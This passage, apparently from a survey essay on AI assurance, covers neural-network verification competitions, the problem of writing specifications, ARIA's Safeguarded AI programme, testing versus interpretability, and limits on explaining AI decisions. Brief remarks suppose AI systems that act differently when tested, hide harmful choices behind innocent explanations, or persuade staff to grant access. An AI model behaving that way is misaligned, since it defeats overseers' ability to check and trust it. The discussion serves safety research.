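The inputs cancel, which gives the exact limit without considering any cases. In larger networks, straight-line bounds are usually somewhat looser than the exact limit, so a tool splits a neuron into its on and off cases and recalculates the bounds, repeating this only as often as necessary. In the worst case, the number of splits still grows exponentially.

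### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools are converging on the combination of straight-line bounds and splitting. The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. A few examples show what the tools had to prove:

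| Network | Weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | the drone remains stable within a set region |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | a sentence and its rewordings all get the same label |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | the advice to pilots meets ten set requirements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
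| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

These are the problems the tools attempted, so a large network being included doesn't mean that anyone verified it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082.

Verification has clearly progressed on some of the smaller networks. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 the organisers allowed about two minutes for each property.

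Most of the properties for image classifiers, though, concern small changes to one particular image, so a proof doesn't show that the classifier recognises other images correctly. One set of problems covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The vision transformers use the same basic design as modern language models, but they were cut down to two or three layers to make verification possible. In the sentence problems, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. That network could give every input the guaranteed label and still misclassify a harmful sentence, if the language model gave the sentence numbers like those of harmless ones.

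The tools can also be wrong. Under the stricter of two ways of counting, three of the seven tools gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, 62 times in all. One tool, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim to give sound proofs, accounted for 55 of these. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false claim of proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding caused further disagreements, because some counterexamples violated the specification on one type of hardware but not on another.

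A proof that a separate program could check would settle most such disputes, but Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. So users of these tools often have to trust a large, complicated verifier instead of a 300-line checker. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the next competition, which again compared tools by speed and by how large a problem they could handle.

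Even a verified network may behave badly once its outputs change its future inputs, as they do when it steers a vehicle. A companion competition, which Sasaki and colleagues described in 2026, tests tools on whole control systems of this kind. One promising approach uses certificates. For example, suppose a ball in a bowl has too little energy to reach the rim, and friction can only take energy away. Anyone who checks those two facts knows, without calculating the ball's path, that it will stay in the bowl. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training AI to find similar quantities for complicated systems and using a small, trusted program to check them.

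### Writing the specification

A more basic difficulty is deciding what to prove. Fox warned in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's foresight, and general-purpose AI makes that foresight much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but verifying that would require a reliable way of reading its beliefs, so the guarantee would again depend on transparency.

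A measurable substitute for harm may not work either. The number of complaints might track harm quite well until a system is optimized to keep that number low, because the system could then lower it by discouraging people from complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that it can be easier to specify what a whole system must do than what each part must do. Nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but a rule that a car must not hit anyone is easier to state. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two versions differ. They argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification or something like one. This last argument is less convincing for testing, since a human judge can recognise many harmful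 answers without a definition of harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials. Even then, a system can be insecure despite a valid proof. They mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000, and a proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been valid throughout.

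Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say one advantage of a written specification is that outsiders could read and challenge it, which they can't do with goals encoded in a network's weights. Ammann's programme includes research on how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

### Modelling an open world

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that proofs about advanced AI would last, because they might become irrelevant the next time theories of physics change. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate enough in many settings, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those settings. A harder problem is that no one can tell from the laws of physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to discover.

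The dispute is clearest over DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI verifying that a DNA sequence's risk of harm is below a set limit. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk critical of such proposals, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus might take years to cause harm.

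A more modest option for proponents is a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This requires comparing sequences but not simulating the body. It would be useful, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen.

Critics also point out that the drones and DNA synthesis machines in use today come with no proof that they can't cause harm. Engineers who verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars showed that the software's design was free of certain errors, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

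Proponents reply that AI will make proofs much easier to produce, and that more capable attackers will make them more necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. Even if they are right, such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody could audit.

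### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of these ideas in the sources above. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper that verifies its outputs.

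The plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it made less sense to pay for specialised ones. The programme moved £18 million from specialised models to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control when they communicate over the internet.

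Ammann's plan sets out aims but doesn't yet report measured results. Its best evidence comes from HACMS, an older American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of verifying software has tended to grow steeply with its size, and Ammann hopes AI can solve this problem. As AI takes over more of the proving, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

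The cybersecurity work would verify software that AI helps to write, which is more achievable than verifying the AI itself. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it can't replace work on AI safety. A secure firewall would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into a power grid, but it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading an employee to let it in.

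## The case for relying on tested performance without explanation

Many people take medicines without knowing how they work, and sometimes their doctors don't know either. Both rely on trials that show the medicine helps. Some philosophers and computer scientists think people can rely on AI in much the same way. In their view, a system with a good record in well-designed tests doesn't need an explanation of how it works or a proof about its behaviour.

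Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory with making bridges safer, and people who favour testing can agree with them about bridges. Engineers know nearly everything that makes a bridge stand or fall, so they can explain a design and rely on the explanation. But doctors have to treat patients even though nobody understands the human body that well.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Researchers can test whether a treatment works without knowing why. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment.

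Treatments that had convincing explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because lung cancer and death were more common among them than in the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

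If explanations are unreliable in medicine, insisting on them could lead to more deaths. Suppose 10,000 people with a serious disease have a scan. An opaque system detects 95 per cent of the cases and an interpretable one detects 90 per cent. A hospital would need a good reason to choose the interpretable system, because it would miss 500 more cases.

Rich Caruana and colleagues found what looks like a good reason not to rely on tested performance alone. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Using the network's predictions to decide which patients could go home would have endangered those with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more readable model because they could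 see the figure for asthma and correct it.

People who favour testing point out that the network was right about who died under the hospitals' usual care, but nobody had tested it on who would die without that care. They conclude that regulators should approve an AI system for a particular task, as they approve a drug for a particular illness. Developers should test it on data from several places, compare it with current practice in a trial and keep checking it once doctors are using it. These rules are sensible, but somebody still has to notice that predicting deaths under usual care is different from predicting deaths without it, and that is easier with a readable model.

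The comparison with drugs works best for systems that do one job. A general chatbot gives medical advice, writes software and talks to lonely people, so no single trial could cover its uses. Developers also replace chatbots often, whereas aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that opacity is the real problem. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. They may be able to pursue those aims directly. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, can compare its model's errors across groups of applicants without interpreting the model.

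### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base their defence of testing on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. It holds that people can be justified in believing something because it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if they can't explain the process. Most of us trust our eyesight on these grounds, for example.

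Their version for computers is "computational reliabilism". In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

- The program's results agree with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Changes to the model's simplifying assumptions don't overturn its results.
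- The methods used to build and run it have a good history.
- Experts in the field endorse it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't provide this trust. Developers often use a second program to explain an opaque one, for example by drawing a heat map of the parts of an image that affected a diagnosis. But the second program can be misleading. If people may trust only programs whose workings they can understand, they need a third program to explain the second, and so on.

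This regress isn't endless, because people can test an explanation. Removing h2 from the distance network shows which account of the network is right, without a second program. So the argument gives people a reason to test explanations, but not to do without them. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they would count transparency as further evidence of reliability. At one point they call transparency necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

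Defenders of reliabilism don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups trust the result and want to keep the baby safe. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues discuss this difference between believing a result and deciding how to act on it in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021). They find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

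In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of evidence was not meant to be complete, and that they would add, for example, measures of how uncertain each result is. They also say that doctors should at least understand the data that goes into a system and be able to judge whether its output is reasonable. Doctors can do this without becoming programmers, but a doctor who can recognise an unreasonable dose is no longer relying only on the program's track record.

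### Whether people meet the same standard

Another argument for accepting opaque systems is that people are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI to a standard no human meets. They quote a researcher who says that lending decisions often depend on the first few seconds and on how much the lender likes the applicant, so a well-dressed young person does better than an unshaven one. Lenders may not know this about themselves, because people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

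In 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said regulators must be able to require more transparent AI in some safety-critical fields, even if it is less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that doctors and judges aren't transparent in this sense. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but doesn't describe what happened in their brain.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think the explanation should take the same form as the reasons people usually give. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means making sense of behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Most people explain one another this way, without describing the underlying mechanism. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the system took their income to be too low to cover the payments, instead of getting a list of weights they couldn't use.

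In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found evidence of a double standard, with people demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

But a double standard may be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument against it. The first premise of that argument is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, nobody should worry that AI needs to be more transparent. The second is doubtful even if the first is true. A prejudiced loan officer affects only their own applicants, while one faulty model can refuse people at every branch of a bank. People might also conclude that human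 decisions need more scrutiny, instead of asking less of machines.

Explanations in everyday terms also have to be faithful. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli writes that such an explanation will often be enough if it tracks the system's behaviour, though he accepts that some cases need a deeper one. Someone has to vary the inputs or look inside the system to check that the explanation tracks its behaviour. In the loan example, they could raise the applicant's income and see whether the decision changes.

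### Barak on alignment without interpretability

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar argument about the most advanced AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he claims that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". By alignment he means, roughly, that a system reliably follows its specification, or the spirit of the specification where the wording is unclear. He says he left out the usual caveats for readability.

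He considers interpretability unnecessary because people already align things they don't fully understand. Companies and large software systems are too complicated for anyone to understand completely, so people hold them to contracts, regulations and technical specifications.

He thinks it is insufficient because the concepts and methods inside AI systems are probably messy. A description simple enough for people to follow might fit a system most of the time, but safety could require one that holds in 99.999 per cent of cases. If he is right, people will have to choose between a readable description and a reliable one, and he thinks reliability matters more. He presents this prediction about what researchers will find inside large models as a suspicion.

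Barak still thinks interpretability could show whether one training method leads to more deception than another, and could help researchers discover other safety methods. He also thinks reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, may be more dependable than studying its weights. He accepts that he may be wrong and that interpretability may be necessary.

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks because companies consist of people, and as Barak points out, humanity has had thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong. AI has different strengths and weaknesses. Barak also says nobody yet knows how to make AI follow specifications as reliably as high-stakes uses require. He has described a way to do without interpretability, but nobody has shown that it works for advanced AI.

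### What a clean test record shows

How far a good record can replace understanding depends partly on how low a failure rate it can establish. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that would give such a clean run only a 5 per cent chance:

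(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The earlier limits for the distance network and the self-driving car came from this rule.

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. The trials also have to resemble real use, and three million versions of the same question don't count as three million independent trials. If developers change the system after a failure, they have to start counting again, strictly speaking.

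For many medical uses, the number of test cases needed is manageable. A few thousand scans can show that one system misses fewer cases than another, and a system doesn't have to be nearly perfect to improve on current practice. The case for relying on testing is strongest in these uses and much weaker where a single failure could be a disaster.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how anyone could show that software meets the most demanding safety standards. In a 2011 retrospective, they recalled that the paper was prompted by a requirement for some safety-critical systems to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or about 340 years for a thousand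 copies running together.

Adding a backup system doesn't make very high reliability easier to demonstrate by testing. Suppose two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and an accident happens only if both fail at once. If their failures are independent, an accident will happen once in a million uses. But the same difficult inputs may make both programs fail, and checking that they don't fail together more often than once in a million uses still takes about three million trials. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from how quickly failures had become rarer as developers fixed faults. They concluded that combining the evidence would help, but not enough to establish the highest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing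 but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Commercial flying is extremely safe, and much of the evidence for that is its record. Barak puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Establishing that rate by the 3/n rule would take about 48 million flights without a fatal accident. Airlines could build such a record only by carrying passengers. Barak notes that it took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and he doesn't expect AI developers to have that long.

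Developers can run AI tests much faster than test flights, so three million trials may be practical if a computer can judge the answers. Even then, a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. An attacker can also cause failures much more often than chance would by searching for the inputs that trigger them, as in the earlier quicksort example.

### When use differs from the test

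All these limits assume that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose a diagnostic system handles three million scans from one hospital without an error, and a second hospital then starts using it. If 2 per cent of the second hospital's patients have a condition that never appeared in the test, the system could be wrong about all of them. Its failure rate there would then be 2 per cent, about 20,000 times the limit from the test.

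An AI system's reliability can depend on where it is used. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it. Unlike a medicine, an AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

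People who favour testing can reasonably answer much of this criticism. They already ask for developers to run trials in several places, look for the conditions under which a system fails, and check it regularly once it is in use. They can add that explaining a model doesn't help predict what patients the next hospital will have.

An explanation can still show which differences matter, as with the classifier that relied on snow. Monitoring the system in use would eventually reveal the same fault, but only after the system had made mistakes. That delay hardly matters for a photo album, but it may be too long for a system that could cause a disaster.

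### Reasons owed to the people affected

Even an accurate system may not give people the reasons they are entitled to. The EU's data protection law mentions a right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions, but only in a non-binding part of the text, as Zerilli and colleagues note. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, goes further. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements.

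The right covers only decisions that rely on the output of high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as those used in employment, education and access to essential services. It excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right. The organisation that used the system provides the explanation, and Article 86 doesn't require an account of how the system computed its output.

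When people can start using this right is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that classify the systems in the annex as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply yet, so a company could dispute a request for an explanation made before December 2027.

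Reliabilists can accept a right like this, because it doesn't require anyone to explain how the system works internally. Durán and Jongsma argue that a patient needs to discuss the possible treatments, their risks and what matters most to them, and that a doctor can have this conversation without explaining the algorithm. If a system offers only one treatment, the patient loses a choice because of how developers designed it, and a transparent system could have the same fault. They add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them. But a doctor can get help from the engineers who design scanners and do understand them, and there may be no such expert for an opaque network.

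The reply is also less convincing when someone needs to challenge a decision. If a lender's system is right about 99 per cent of applicants, a person refused a loan can't tell from that figure whether it was wrong about them. If they learn that the system counted a debt they have already repaid, they can show the decision was a mistake.

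## The argument that some AI decisions can never be fully explained

A lender can give a rejected applicant enough reasons to challenge the decision while leaving out most of what its system computed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that for some decisions nobody could ever supply the rest in a form people would understand. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he makes two claims:

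- **Unexplainability:** for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible.
- **Incomprehensibility:** for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100 per cent accurate.

If the second claim is true of a decision, so is the first, at least when "comprehensible" means comprehensible to people. Yampolskiy thinks another AI would face a similar problem, because a copy of a network's weights is no more of an explanation to a second network than to a person.

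Both claims apply only to "certain decisions". Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he expects AI systems to range from completely explainable to completely unexplainable. His main concern is superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, acting in new and unrestricted settings.

### The loan example

Yampolskiy imagines a lender whose system uses 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100, with the network's weights, would tell the applicant very little. The system could instead list only the one or two most important facts, but the others also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

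He gives no scores, so suppose the system adds up points and approves anyone whose total is above zero. An applicant's income and credit history add 3 points between them, and the 98 minor factors subtract 0.05 points each:

3 − (98 × 0.05) = 3 − 4.9 = −1.9

The system refuses the loan, although an explanation based on the two leading factors predicts that it will approve it.

Such an explanation could be wrong about this applicant but right about nearly all others. Suppose each minor factor either subtracts 0.05 or has no effect, with equal probability and independently of the others. Someone with the same income and credit history is refused only if at least 60 of the 98 minor factors count against them. About 98 per cent of such applicants would get the loan, as the two-factor explanation predicts.

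But this decision does have a short and accurate explanation: "Your income and credit history added 3 points, but 98 minor factors took off 0.05 each." The explanation can be short because the minor factors all have the same effect. If each had a different effect that depended on all the others, an accurate explanation might have to be nearly as long as the calculation. So the example shows that leaving things out can make an explanation false. Whether a decision has a short explanation that leaves out nothing important depends on how regular the calculation is.

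### The counting argument

Yampolskiy makes a more general argument by treating explanation as a form of compression. He writes that a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. He points out that a number can represent any combination of data and model, and that no method can shorten every number without losing information.

Counting shows why. Computers store numbers as strings of 0s and 1s, and there are 2^n strings of n digits. Shortening a string by at least k digits leaves at most n − k, and there are only 2^(n−k+1) − 1 strings that short. Each short string can stand for only one original, since otherwise nobody could tell which one it meant. The share of strings that any method can shorten by k digits or more is therefore

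(2^(n−k+1) − 1) / 2^n < 2^(1−k)

For k = 10, the limit is 1/512, or just under 0.2 per cent. With any method, more than 99.8 per cent of all million-digit strings can't be shortened by even 10 digits.

The theorem is sound, but it is about the set of all strings and doesn't tell us whether a particular string has a short description. For example, "Write 01 half a million times" describes a string of a million digits. The theorem counts every string equally, as if someone had chosen a network's weights by tossing coins. Training usually starts from random weights but adjusts them to fit data, and the data contain patterns. One sentence describes what the distance network's six weights do. Larger networks may have far less regularity, but researchers have to examine them to find out.

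An explanation can also leave out whatever doesn't affect the decision, which Yampolskiy allows by asking for only relevant information. If each minor factor in the loan example could subtract at most 0.02 points, all 98 together could subtract at most 1.96. Two leading factors worth 3 points would then guarantee approval, and naming them would fully explain why the system approved the loan.

Length is also a poor measure of how easy something is to understand. A compressed computer file contains the same information as the original in less space, but nobody can read it. The readable code that Olah hoped to extract from a network would be as long as the core of Linux, but people could study it piece by piece.

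In a 2021 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, Yampolskiy concedes that leaving one last variable out of an explanation may not matter much when the explainer and the listener are about equally intelligent. He expects the share left out to grow as the gap in intelligence widens. That is a prediction about superintelligent AI, and the counting argument doesn't establish it.

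Yampolskiy also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which could itself be unsafe. That drawback doesn't make explanation impossible, and people could choose to accept it, just as a hospital could choose an interpretable system that misses more cases.

### Treating explanations as proofs

Yampolskiy treats a perfect explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a proof that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves would explain why a chess program made it. But proofs can be too long for anyone to read or too complicated to follow. Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms and rules that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without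 a proof. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, he reasons, some decisions have no explanation.

This treats two questions as one: why the system made the decision, and whether the decision was right. The chess proof answers the second, while a record of every step the program took answers the first. Such a record exists whenever a computer has finished making a decision. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theorems about the limits of AI, Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves describe the full record as the only perfectly correct explanation. So Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from accurately explaining a decision that a computer has already made, but the record may be far too long to understand.

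The survey lists both 2019 claims as unproven. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the arguments for them assume an explanation is a proof, and don't define what an explanation's accuracy is measured against. They count a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. It defines comprehension as the ability to produce correct proofs about a system, and shows that a system can't comprehend itself in that sense. This doesn't imply that people can't comprehend other systems.

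Brcic and Yampolskiy add their own theorem, with only a sketch of a proof, that for any explanation shorter than the full record, other explanations fit the decision equally well. A person checking the decision can't tell which is true. A dishonest system could exploit this by choosing harmful decisions that have innocent explanations. The theorem assumes that the checker has no other evidence. Someone who can change the inputs or remove parts of the system may be able to rule out some of the explanations.

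Much of the remaining case depends on human limits. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas an AI can work with millions. Yampolskiy compares explaining a superintelligent system's decisions to people with explaining where babies come from to a small child. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he agrees that writing, computers and specialised AI can help people do better, but he thinks a large gap would remain. A team might also understand an explanation that no single member could. That wouldn't refute his claim, which is about what any one human can completely understand, but it could be enough for many practical purposes.

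He also cites Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. For any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. People object that developers design AI systems, so they don't have to deal with every possible program. In the interview, he replies that perhaps one project in ten has a safety team, so the rest are in effect producing arbitrary code. But careless code isn't arbitrary in the sense the theorem requires. The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still analyse a particular program, as in the two-case proof about the distance network.

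### Finding the shortest explanation of a decision

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. For many other problems, called NP-complete, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

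Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to compare kinds of models. They considered models with on/off inputs and a yes/no output, and asked several questions about individual decisions. The loan example gives a sense of them, if each factor is either on or off:

- How many inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? The answer is 39, because turning off 39 minor factors leaves 59, which subtract only 2.95 points.
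- What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision, whatever the others are? Any 60 of the minor factors will do, because they subtract 3 points and the leading factors can't add more than that.
- If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? With the two leading factors fixed, about 98 per cent of them do.

The first two answers are easy to find because the system simply adds up points. Someone can rank the factors by their effect and work down the list. Barceló and colleagues proved that this works for every model of that kind, known as a linear model, but that the same questions are much harder for neural networks:

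| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs settle the decision? | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs settle the decision? | tractable | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the inputs lead to a yes? | #P-complete | tractable | #P-complete |

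A coNP-complete problem is, roughly, as hard as showing that an NP-complete problem has no solution. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

Neural networks are difficult to check because they can represent any logical formula. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, and max(0, 1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Combinations of these two neurons can express any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Suppose someone builds a network from a formula with 100 inputs and finds that it returns 0 for one set of values. Checking whether it returns 0 for every set of values requires determining whether the formula can ever be true, which is an NP-complete problem. A method that could quickly check every network would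 also solve that problem quickly.

These worst-case results show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method answers the questions correctly for every network, but they don't show that trained networks contain such puzzles. Barceló and colleagues say a better analysis would focus less on the worst case and more on what makes a model hard to interpret in practice. They also don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. The result for decision trees supports that caution. Anyone can follow a decision through a small tree, yet finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision is NP-complete for trees in general.

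An explanation doesn't have to be the shortest possible. A list of 70 factors that determines the loan decision is as accurate as a list of 60. But for neural networks, even checking that a proposed list determines the decision is hard in the worst case.

Depth may add to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights have limited precision and an assumption from complexity theory holds.

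### Searching for circuits

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for circuits inside the network, so results about inputs don't directly cover their work. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a set of neurons, and call it sufficient for an input if those neurons alone produce the network's output.

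In the distance network, h1 is a sufficient circuit for the inputs 7 and 3 because it produces the answer 4 without h2. For 3 and 7, h2 is sufficient. Both are needed to handle every pair of inputs, so a circuit found on a few examples may fail on others.

The basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit within a given size limit for a given network and input. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of 10 neurons, and a computer testing a billion sets a second would need more than eight million years to test them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding such a circuit is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. So no method can be fast for every network unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

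The problem remains hard for shallower networks. Many versions of it also remain hard when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, or when the method only has to be right most of the time.

Some less demanding searches are tractable. One looks for a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without, though it may also contain many it doesn't need. To find one, a researcher can list the neurons in any order and remove them from the front until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the next one removed is essential to it. With 1,000 neurons, the researcher can find such a point in about 10 tests by repeatedly halving the range in which the change must occur.

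These theorems concern worst cases too, and they cover multilayer perceptrons, which are networks like the distance network with more neurons and layers. Language models contain such networks along with other parts. Adolfi and colleagues defend their focus on the worst case partly by citing experiments in which existing methods often disagree or find circuits that aren't faithful. We would expect these results if the problem were hard in practice, but the methods could also be poor. A circuit that is hard to find may still exist, and once somebody proposes one for a particular input, anyone can test it by running it.

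### Attribution scores

Many widely used tools explain a decision by giving each input a score for its contribution. Here "feature" means one of the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income, and researchers call the scores feature attributions. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare the case in question with a baseline, such as an average applicant or an input of all zeros. Both satisfy two conditions:

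- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline.
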